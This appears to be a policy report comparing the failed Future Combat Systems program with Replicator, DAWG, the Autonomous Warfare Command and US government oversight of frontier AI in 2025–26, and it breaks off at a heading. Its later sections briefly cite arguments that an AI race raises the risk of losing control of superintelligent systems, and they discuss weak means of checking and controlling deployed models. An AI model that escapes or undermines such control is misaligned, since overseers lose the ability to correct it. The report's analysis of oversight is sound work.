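In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The Pentagon wanted drones cheap enough to lose in battle, which it called "attritable", to counter China's advantage in numbers in a possible Pacific war.

Replicator's requirement was much simpler than any in FCS. Officials publicly committed to a quantity and a date, and they could pick whichever products would meet them. The Congressional Research Service noted that Replicator was not a traditional acquisition program, according to Inkstick. The Pentagon relied on partnerships with companies and powers it already had, which let it start quickly but left Replicator without its own budget line. It chose products such as AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 and Anduril's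 Altius-600, and brought in seven software companies to help the drones work as swarms.

By Replicator's deadline, the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems, not thousands, according to a Congressional Research Service review that WTMA (2025) reported. Current and former officials gave DefenseScoop (2025) the same rough figure. The Pentagon has classified the exact number. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase until a few months earlier, nevertheless declared "mission accomplished" in an interview with Inside Defense. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more drones were on contract, but the original goal was to field them. Replicator therefore missed its target, though it delivered more usable equipment in two years than FCS did in six.

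The Wall Street Journal looked into why, and Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that generally favors a more restrained US foreign policy, summarized the findings. Some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make in the numbers the Pentagon needed. Some were unfinished, or existed only as a concept, when officials selected them. Units had trouble connecting the drones to existing command systems. The Pentagon also struggled to get software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them.

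Two of these problems also occurred in FCS. GAO's readiness standard was meant to stop officials from choosing a product that exists only as a concept, and Replicator's short deadline made this mistake worse because officials had no time to wait for the product to mature. The missing swarm software resembles the FCS network because the hardest part of both was getting different machines to work together.

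The consequences were much smaller, though, because a unit without swarm software can still fly its drones one at a time, whereas a light FCS vehicle without its network would have lost much of its protection. Replicator could therefore fail at its most ambitious aim and still leave the military with useful drones.

Replicator's supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that its more important mission was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology, and that it did this. The claim is hard to test, partly because it is much vaguer than the original target. As FCS fell behind, its managers also moved toward goals that were easier to meet.

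### From $226 million to $54.6 billion

The Pentagon folded Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office it set up in 2025. DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much.

The comparison exaggerates the growth in drone spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, so some of the increase comes from putting scattered work under one office. It was still a very large request for an office with a short record. DefenseScoop (2026) noted in April that officials had said little about DAWG's progress since its creation.

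Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the budget, told reporters that DAWG would develop and buy capabilities in increments rather than keep purchasing "one set baseline" forever. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, described the office as a pathfinder whose staff were testing products alongside companies and giving them immediate feedback. If DAWG works this way, officials can drop a poor drone after one batch, an option FCS did not have for its network.

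The plan's weak point is its source of funding. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that $1 billion would come from the normal budget and $53.6 billion from a separate reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Hurst said the Pentagon had put funding for fast-changing technology in the reconciliation bill because it would have more freedom over when to spend the money. He also described such items as one-time increases.

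Senate appropriators rejected this reasoning. In their *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they wrote that the military needed steady yearly increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve its goals. They also noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money in the previous reconciliation law almost a year after it passed. This weakens the argument that the method is fast, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon spent the money badly. A slower pace might even be a good sign if officials were waiting for test results.

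By autumn the separate bill was in serious doubt. The main steps were these:

- **June:** Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it might give up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones if the bill failed, as Freedberg reported in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026).
- **September:** Lieutenant General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, said he did not know whether the office would get the full amount and feared losing momentum if it got nothing.
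- **October:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*.
- **November:** Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", as Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reported.

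Congress's regular spending bills would provide far less. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion. In *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee adds $3 billion and spreads the drone money across the military services. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion request, DAWG's efforts would get about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted, but still almost 18 times the 2026 amount.

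That outcome may suit the technology better than the original request. GAO advises holding back the largest sums until a product has been shown to work, and DAWG has not publicly shown this for software that commands mixed groups of drones. But companies are unlikely to build factories for a customer whose budget could be $4 billion or $54 billion, and this uncertainty affects production more than research.

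### A command with a date

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense policy bill that would permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services, as Special Operations Command does. A committee staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that senators wanted a four-star command that would speed up drone adoption and later hand the services the job of supplying drone units.

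Hegseth announced his own version, called Autonomous Warfare Command, on September 30. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wanted it to have some of the powers of a military service and to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". He set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare it, with a target date of October 1, 2027.

The newest details come from a November 30 memorandum described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Project Agincourt's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want the command to be able to begin its work, a stage called initial operational capability, by October 1, 2027. They gave the Pentagon until December 31 to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress and until January 7 to send the president a nominee for commander.

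Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, which Congress had not passed by early December. West and Strasiser wrote that without it the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon could probably use that power to create a similar command with less authority of its own. The start-up money was also due to come from the reconciliation bill, which was in doubt, as Myers reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026).

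A senior leader announced the new command's opening date before anyone had settled how to meet it, as General Shinseki did with his 96-hour promise. The opening date could do much less damage, because opening the command six months late would not require redesigning any drones. Engineers spent years designing vehicles to fit Shinseki's promise. The risk is greater if the command's staff start choosing equipment to meet the date, since Replicator also had a deadline and bought some unfinished products.

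Putting buyers and users in one organization should shorten the time between a soldier's complaint and a better drone, which is the main argument for it. But the officials who chose a drone would also judge how well it worked in the field. The Army officials who shared decisions with Boeing had the same problem of judging their own choices. Someone outside the command would still need to test the equipment, as DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, did with the FCS spin-outs.

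### The argument from Ukraine

The case for speed is strong and rests mainly on the war in Ukraine. Hegseth argued that the war's lesson is that a military needs a system built to adapt, not that a particular drone wins wars. When one side learns to jam a drone's radio, the other has to change the drone, and a requirement written several years earlier is of little help.

FCS suffered because its requirements changed little in response to the roadside bombs in Iraq. A program that replaced its equipment every year or two could have adapted much sooner.

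The argument also rests on cost. In Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026), Marks said that an enemy can use a $100,000 drone to attack a $2 billion ship. The ship costs as much as 20,000 drones, so an attacker that lost 5,000 drones for every ship it sank would spend only a quarter of the ship's price. This leaves out the cost of launching the drones and the ship's other uses, but the gap is so large that a rough calculation is enough.

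It is less clear how much of Ukraine's experience carries over. Ukrainian units learn quickly because they use drones in combat every day, and many of their targets are close by. In the Pacific, drones would have to fly much farther, which would make them larger and more expensive. A peacetime military also has to find out what works through exercises, which are slower and less reliable tests than combat.

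Autonomy Global's commentary *$55 Billion for Autonomous Warfare* raised similar doubts. Critics of the plan worried that the US military has no shared doctrine for using autonomous units at scale, lacks suitable organizations to command them, and mostly lacks the feedback it needs to learn from experience and make better purchases. These are opinions. The new command is partly meant to address the last two problems, but the lack of shared doctrine would remain even if Congress provided all the money.

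Marks described another drawback of buying many products quickly. On a visit to a Special Forces unit in Alabama, he heard that its soldiers were operating six to eight different unmanned systems, each requiring its own skills. He wants to standardize on one or two, which would simplify training and make it easier to write software that commands them together.

Standardizing also brings back some of the risk in FCS. If DAWG chooses its standard drone too soon, it may lock the services into a design just before an enemy learns to defeat it. It would be safer to standardize the controls and the data format and let the drones change. Marks is also working on common control interfaces, so this may be his intention. The programs are classified, so outsiders can't tell how far he has got.

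### The Navy's robots and the Army's headset

Two GAO reports from June 2026 show that the older pattern continues in newer technology. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) summarizes a classified report on the Navy that GAO finished in March 2025, after working on it for more than two years and interviewing over 200 officials.

The Navy has worked on unmanned vessels for decades but has turned few of them into regular programs. Its two largest such efforts are the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel and the Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle. The Navy fixed the requirements for both early. GAO found that both then ran into the kind of problems that lead to long delays and equipment that is less relevant by the time it arrives.

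GAO mostly blamed the way the Navy was organized. The Navy's offices for ships, submarines and aircraft each planned and paid for their own robots, which competed for money with the ships, submarines and carriers those offices cared about most. A technology useful to all of them could easily be underfunded. For example, if three programs each needed software that lets vehicles avoid collisions on their own, each office might see a modest item in its own budget and put it behind something more urgent, even though the combined need was large. GAO also found that leadership changes had slowed reforms that the Navy had for more than a decade recognized as necessary.

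This is close to the problem that FCS was designed to solve. The Army decided to develop a brigade's equipment together because its branches coordinated badly. The Navy's experience supports the Army's view of the problem but not its solution, which was to put all the technologies on one schedule. GAO recommended that the Navy manage its robots as a portfolio, a group of separate projects under one leader who can move money between them. If one project fails, the others can continue.

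The Navy agreed orally with GAO's three recommendations and put its robotic purchases under a single executive later in 2025. GAO still listed all three recommendations as open in June 2026 because it had not yet confirmed what the Navy had done. GAO's findings describe the Navy before that change, so they are not evidence that the new arrangement has failed.

The Army's headset program, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), is a clearer failure. It was supposed to give soldiers in close combat a display that laid digital information over what they saw. The Army began it in 2018, and the estimated cost reached $1.8 billion. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Army has produced nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, but they do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. The Army may use some for testing. It has started another program,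 Soldier Borne Mission Command, to develop a replacement.

IVAS is a warning because it resembles the quick, repeated development that reformers recommend. The Army made three versions in eight years, but it produced thousands of the early ones before it had a headset that soldiers could use. Developing in versions saves money only if production runs stay small until users accept the product. The FCS ground sensors also met most of their requirements but were of little use to a platoon, and the Army learned this after buying only enough for a test unit.

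### Abolishing the requirements system

In 2025 Hegseth ordered the end of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process the Pentagon had used to approve weapon requirements since 2003. No single process has replaced it. Each service now has more control over its own requirements, and Hegseth gave the services 90 days to start reviewing how they write them. The joint board that used to approve requirements is supposed to focus on ranking the military's most important operational problems, and a new board is meant to direct money toward solving them.

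A second memorandum, in November 2025, required the Pentagon to prioritize fast delivery of equipment and to use its legal flexibility as fully as possible. Congress supported this approach in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which created "portfolio acquisition executives", who each control the plans and budgets of a whole group of programs. The act requires them to develop equipment in repeated cycles and lets them change or end a project.

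Abolishing the old system might not have helped FCS. Critics of that system complained mainly that approval took too long, but the Army wrote the FCS requirements too quickly to analyze them properly, and the joint board approved them anyway. The board was evidently a weak check, so losing it would do little harm in a case like FCS. But a service that approves its own requirements needs to hear objections from somewhere else.

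The power to change a requirement later is probably the more valuable reform. The Army changed the FCS requirements slowly and never formally dropped the 19-ton limit. A portfolio executive could have asked whether making the vehicles light enough for a C-130 was worth the difficulty, and could have canceled them while keeping the small robot.

GAO wrote in June 2026 that it was too soon to see results. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that lawmakers have worried that the Pentagon is not using the flexibility it already has, and the Senate's policy bill includes measures to hold it accountable. The new rules also leave some old incentives in place. GAO noted that the F-35 program had paid contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery, and let them earn part of the fee for aircraft up to 60 days late. Boeing's FCS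 contract had allowed about 90 days.

### A minimum viable product, reviewed every six months

GAO wants the Pentagon to adopt the methods of successful commercial companies. These companies start with a minimum viable product, or basic first version. At least every six months, managers review the business case, reassessing whether customers need the product, what it should include, what it is worth to the company and when it can be ready. They hold back the largest sums until they have tested a design for this first version.

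The bicycle lamp used to explain the readiness levels can also illustrate this process. Suppose the company wants the lamp to store power so that it stays lit at traffic lights. After six months, the generator works but the battery fails in the cold. The managers decide to sell a lamp that shines only while the wheel turns, and they leave room in the casing for a battery. Six months later, they look at the battery again. If cyclists have started buying cheap rechargeable lamps by then, the managers can stop work on the battery, having spent little.

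GAO describes three overlapping stages of work. Teams first design the product with models and simulations, then test prototypes that combine the hardware and software in the conditions where people will use them, and finally prepare the product for production. The second stage matters most in a comparison with FCS, because the Army also ran many simulations but planned to test a large network only after settling the vehicle designs.

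This advice suits drones very well but some other weapons less well. A drone with half the planned range is still usable, and the next batch can fly farther. It is harder to define a first version of a light armored vehicle whose safety depends on a network of thousands of radios. The Army could have tried the idea with one company before designing a brigade, as RAND suggested, but that would have shown little about how a much larger network would perform. The reviews would still have helped by making managers repeatedly decide whether a vehicle that had grown from 19 tons to 27 was worth buying.

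A military also lacks some of the signals that guide a company. Customers stop buying a bad lamp within weeks, but soldiers have to use the equipment they are issued, and a weapon may not be used in battle for years. The Pentagon would need frequent trials with ordinary soldiers to give a six-month review the feedback that companies get from customers. GAO wrote that new policies would succeed only if the Pentagon's culture changed, and nearly all its earlier recommendations on this method remain unimplemented.

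### How the new programs compare with FCS

| Feature | FCS | Replicator | DAWG and the new command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | One brigade design joined by one network | Thousands of cheap drones of several types | Unmanned systems for all the services, with common standards |
| Requirements | 560, mostly slow to change | In public, a quantity and a date | Not public; officials plan to buy in increments |
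| Technology at the start | Most critical technologies below TRL 6 | A mixture of real products and unfinished ones | Classified |
| First deadline | A battalion ready by December 2010 | August 2025 | A command able to start work by October 1, 2027 |
| Money | Up to $159 billion projected over the whole program | No budget line of its own | $54.6 billion requested for one year, nearly all in a doubtful bill |
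| If one part failed | The vehicles lost much of their protection | Units could use the other drones | Units could probably use other systems |
| Software to join the parts | Unfinished at cancellation | Inadequate for mixed swarms | No public results |

The newer programs avoid the most damaging feature of FCS, the dependence of every part on the others. However, they still begin by announcing a date, and they lack proven software for making different machines fight together. The 2027 request would also have provided a great deal of money before there was public evidence that the software works.

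Outside scrutiny has become harder. GAO published findings on FCS every year while the program ran, and Congress used them to set a deadline for a decision. Marks says all of DAWG's systems are classified. Auditors can still examine classified programs and report to members of Congress, as GAO did with the Navy's robots. But GAO released the public version of that report almost 15 months after the classified one, without the details of the Navy's systems, and drone designs can change several times in that period.

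## Government direction of frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build the leading American frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. These companies decide what to build and raise most of the money privately, whereas the Army wrote the requirements for FCS and paid for its development. In a review of federal AI purchases, GAO cited reports that industry invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024. The Army had expected to spend $159 billion on FCS over the program's life.

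Officials can still influence who uses the models, when and for what. The table lists the ways they can do this, from least control to most.

| Kind of control | What officials decide | US case | Who builds the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying models | Which supplier, and on what terms | Pentagon contracts | Companies |
| Setting deadlines for use | How soon staff must have them | Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Companies |
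| Funding shared computing | Which problems to work on | Genesis Mission | National laboratories and partners |
| Limiting release | Who gets a new model, and when | June 2026 order and export controls | Companies |
| Owning development | The goal, the design and the budget | Proposals only | The government or its contractors |

### Buying models

A government that buys a finished model can test it first, which removes much of the technical risk that made FCS fail. But it has to accept the company's terms of use or negotiate new ones.

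In February 2026 one such negotiation failed. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, reports that Anthropic refused to loosen contract language barring the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company, and Anthropic asked a federal appeals court to suspend the label. The Army did not have this problem with Boeing, because nobody else was buying FCS. An AI company has many other customers, so it can refuse the government's terms, although the label may drive some of those customers away.

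Agencies are also poorly placed to learn from these purchases. Officials at four agencies, including the Defense Department, told GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons learned because their policies did not require it. RAND could reconstruct what went wrong with FCS partly because the Army had written its own reviews of the program's failure.

### The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, the name the administration now uses for the Defense Department. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counted it as the third such strategy in four years. The six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026) told every part of the military to help create an "AI-first" fighting force. It named seven "pace-setting projects":

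- **Swarm Forge:** elite units and technology companies look for new ways of fighting with AI and against it
- **Agent Network:** AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target
- **Ender's Foundry:** AI makes combat simulations faster and more useful
- **Open Arsenal:** engineers turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years"
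- **Project Grant:** planners replace fixed military postures with changing pressure on an opponent
- **GenAI.mil:** three million civilian and military staff get access to leading commercial models
- **Enterprise Agents:** the department develops agents for its office work

Hegseth attached a deadline to nearly everything.

| Time allowed | Task |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Each service, command and agency picks at least three projects of its own to follow the seven |
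| 90 days | The AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
| 180 days | Contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use" |
| Six months | Users demonstrate each of the seven projects for the first time |
| Every month | Project leaders report progress, including speed of deployment |
| 30 days after a model's public release | Military users have the model |

The rule on lawful use came a month before the break with Anthropic, over contract language of the kind it was meant to remove.

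The strategy differs from FCS in that most of its dates are for using existing technology. It also calls for small teams, user feedback within days, and systems whose parts an outside company can replace without the main contractor's help. The FCS network had no parts that could be replaced this way. GAO now recommends much the same approach for weapons.

The 30-day rule is harder to defend. The 30 days must cover security checks, installation and any testing on military tasks. GAO thought even the 8 to 12 weeks the Army allowed for studying its last spin-out test were too short. Thirty days may be enough for a writing assistant, whose user can see a bad paragraph and fix it, but it seems much too short for software that helps choose targets. The rule makes no exception for such software.

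Hegseth also told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". GAO's TRL 7 standard was a Pentagon preference, not law, so a board like this could have waived it for FCS.

Future funding is to depend mainly on measures of use and effect on missions. Use is much easier to measure, and officials who rely on it may reward a popular tool over a valuable one. The Army made a similar mistake when it paid Boeing for completing reviews without specifying how good the results had to be.

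Hegseth argued for speed because of competition and the pace of the technology. He wrote that the military "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. His argument is stronger than the one the Army made for FCS, because tanks stay useful for decades, while a model that took ten years to reach soldiers would be obsolete when it arrived. However, he published no estimate of either risk, so it is unclear what test result would persuade him to wait.

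### The Genesis Mission

President Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), on November 24, 2025. It calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department is to build a platform that joins its national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. Because these models are specialized, the Mission is mostly a program to apply AI to science and does not compete with the companies' general-purpose systems.

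| Due date | What the Energy Secretary had to do |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
| February 22 | Identify the available computing |
| March 24 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| July 22 | Review laboratories where AI could direct robots in experiments |
| August 21 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
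| November 24 | Report to the President, then do so every year |

The department said its work would focus on energy, discovery science and national security, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025). In December 2025 it announced investments of more than $320 million and agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The investments equal a little over 0.1 percent of what industry reportedly spent on AI in 2024. The order provided no funds and made the August demonstration subject to congressional appropriations.

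Despite the comparison, the Manhattan Project had a single goal, and it was easy to tell when that goal was met. The Mission has at least 20 goals, in fields from nuclear fusion to semiconductors. This limits the damage from any one failure, since a disappointing fusion model would not stop work on semiconductors, but it also makes success harder to judge. Officials could meet the August milestone with a modest demonstration on the easiest goal.

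The order requires the yearly report to cover measurable scientific advances and prototypes, which is a better test than counting users. But the report goes to the President, and the order does not require the department to publish it or send it to Congress. GAO published its yearly FCS reports and sent them to Congress, which controlled the budget.

### Eighteen days of export controls

In the spring of 2026 the administration opposed government checks on new models. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a White House post which argued that such "overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". But Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities, and within months the government was deciding who could use some models:

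- **May:** Trump delayed an order that would have set up voluntary reporting on advanced models. He said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).
- **June 2:** He signed a slimmer version.
- **June 12:** The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both for everyone a day later.
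- **June 26:** Commerce let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5.
- **June 30:** Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported.

The June 2 order concerns the hacking ability of AI models. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Officials gave themselves until August 1 to design a framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner got it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* adds that the tests used to make these decisions are classified, and that the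 government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The order rules out any mandatory license for new models.

Ten days later, Commerce used a different power, its authority under export law to tell a company by letter that a product now needs a license. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the government does not publish these letters, which usually concern particular customers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. Its letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Lawfare describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

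Commerce acted seven weeks before the framework was due, so Anthropic had no agreed test to meet, whereas Boeing had written requirements for FCS, though they were flawed. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the ban, he wrote in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place".

The administration kept some control after lifting the ban. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, cites two people who said in July that officials were choosing which organizations got the newest models. The companies had previously made that choice. OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

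The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, and R Street, a right-leaning one, called the June 12 directive mandatory preclearance. The framework is still legally voluntary, but a company that declines to take part knows that Commerce has already shut off two models with a letter. It is fair to call this a licensing power that the government uses occasionally, without the published rules and appeals of a normal licensing system.

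All this control also applies only after a company has designed and trained its model, which in a weapon program would be near the production decision. The government has no equivalent of Milestone B, where it could ask whether a planned model is safe to start building.

### Proposals for a government-led project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. It also wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to have the Pentagon give their supplies the highest priority rating. The companies would still have done the work, but the government would have set the goal and paid for much of the work.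 A year later, the Genesis Mission executive order also compared its program to the Manhattan Project, but it left the frontier models with the companies.

Critics have mostly attacked the race that such a project would start. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would respond if the United States tried to build a decisive weapon, perhaps by sabotaging the project or escalating. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the case for racing defeats itself. If superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth a race, a race also raises the risks of war, losing control of the system and concentrating too much power in a few hands.

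FCS adds a more practical objection. No single trial can test whether a system is "as good as humans at everything," and this requirement resembles the FCS requirements for "agility and versatility," which had no thresholds. Today's competing companies also try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did, and a single national program might end that.

The proposal has one clear advantage for oversight. A government that paid for development could demand test results and security records before training began, and Congress could demand them from the government. But officials might not act on them, as the Pentagon's approval of FCS in 2003 showed.

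### GAO's review of military AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, requested by a Senate committee and published on October 14, 2026, is the fullest public audit of the military's own use of AI. It examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which rests on six general principles from a 2021 memorandum. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memorandum signals what the department wants but does not have the force of a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

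Pentagon officials counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. They told GAO that the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each, and asked about matters such as automatic target recognition and AI agents:

- Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.
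- Six had identified risks in using the system in real operations.
- Four said that none of the system's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system's outputs after deployment.

GAO warned that its ten cases do not represent all 378, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so the push for speed did not cause the gaps GAO found. GAO has yet to measure the effects of that push.

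The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which supports the whole department, had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. In April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan. The council where the services compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to the GAO report as recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during those months.

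GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, but a GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by October 22, only eight days after GAO published the recommendations.

A change in the chain of command may matter more than the vacancies. In August 2025 the Pentagon had its AI office, which includes the Responsible AI Division, report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. Five months later Hegseth put the same under secretary in charge of the Barrier Removal Board, so one official is now responsible for both the safeguards and the removal of obstacles to deployment.

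DOT&E, the testing office that evaluated the FCS spin-outs, has also shrunk. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's authorized civilian posts cut from 126 to 30. He expected the cut to save $300 million a year and make the force more efficient. The office later regained some staff, but GAO warned that it would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the staffing limits continued.

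### What FCS overseers knew

The framework for testing new models is even harder to examine than the Pentagon's projects. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August 2026 and sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) objected on the group's behalf that the executive branch was choosing who could release products without oversight from Congress or the public. This is an advocate's account, since the group is a party to the case.

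The government replied on October 30 that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what it withheld:

- the seven-page framework, dated July 31
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cited as its record of the framework's legal authority
- 28 messages, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early

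Officials said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partner lists came from companies' confidential customer records. Both reasons are plausible for parts of the material. Publishing the exact hacking test, for example, could help a company or an enemy prepare for it. The reasons are less convincing for withholding everything, including which officials decide and how a company can appeal. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

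*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The Freedom of Information Act does not limit what Congress can demand, so some members may know more than the public.

| Question | FCS overseers had | AI overseers have |
|---|---|---|
| What must the system do? | 560 requirements, and a record of changes to them | General principles for military AI; a classified test for new models |
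| Is it ready? | A rating for each critical technology, updated in GAO's reports | A count of military uses that is probably too low |
| What will it cost? | The Army's estimates and several independent ones | Partial figures, since companies pay for most development |
| Does it work for users? | DOT&E reports on each item that soldiers tried | A smaller DOT&E, and monthly reports inside the Pentagon |
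| When will someone decide whether to stop? | A review that Congress had ordered for 2009 | No comparable date |

The information about FCS was far from perfect, but auditors could compare a 2003 forecast with a 2009 result because both were written down. Auditors of a military AI system might not get the information for such a comparison from the supplier. One Air Force official told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

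Fortune (2026) reports that Pentagon officials now use AI to help write mandatory reports to Congress, the number of which grew from about 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. This could free staff for better work, but a report is useful to Congress only if an official has checked it.

Anyone can test a commercial AI model on the day of its release, and researchers regularly find faults that its developer missed. This gives AI overseers an advantage that FCS overseers lacked, since nobody outside the program could try an FCS brigade. However, only the Pentagon and its suppliers can test a version of a model that the military has connected to its own data and weapons.

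## Do the lessons carry over to frontier AI?

The argument that FCS holds a warning for AI has four steps:

1. The Army committed FCS to requirements and dates before anyone knew whether the technology could meet them.
2. That commitment did much to sink the program.
3. AI programs that a government directs make the same kind of commitment.
4. Those programs therefore need the gates that FCS lacked, meaning points at which work or money stops until tests have shown that the technology is ready.

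The record supports the claims about FCS. The Army left most of its technical analysis until after Milestone B. The wars and a new secretary help to explain the cancellation, but they didn't make the vehicles too heavy. The claims about AI are less secure, because AI develops so differently that the history of FCS may not have much bearing on it.

### Which AI programs make the same commitment?

The closest match to Future Combat Systems is the US-China commission's 2024 proposal for a government project to acquire artificial general intelligence. It would commit the government to a goal before anybody knew how to reach it, much as the Army did in 2003, but it remains a proposal.

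Current programs commit to less than Future Combat Systems did. The Genesis Mission spreads its work over many separate challenges. The Pentagon's 30-day rule sets a deadline for using a model that a company has already finished, so meeting it requires no new invention.

The 30-day rule, however, depends on the unproven assumption that military staff can find out within a month whether a new model is safe enough for each job they give it. If nobody has a reliable way to do that, the Pentagon has set a deadline without knowing whether its testers can meet it. The comparison with FCS therefore holds for current programs mainly if "the technology" includes the means of checking and controlling a model.

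### Capability that nobody ordered

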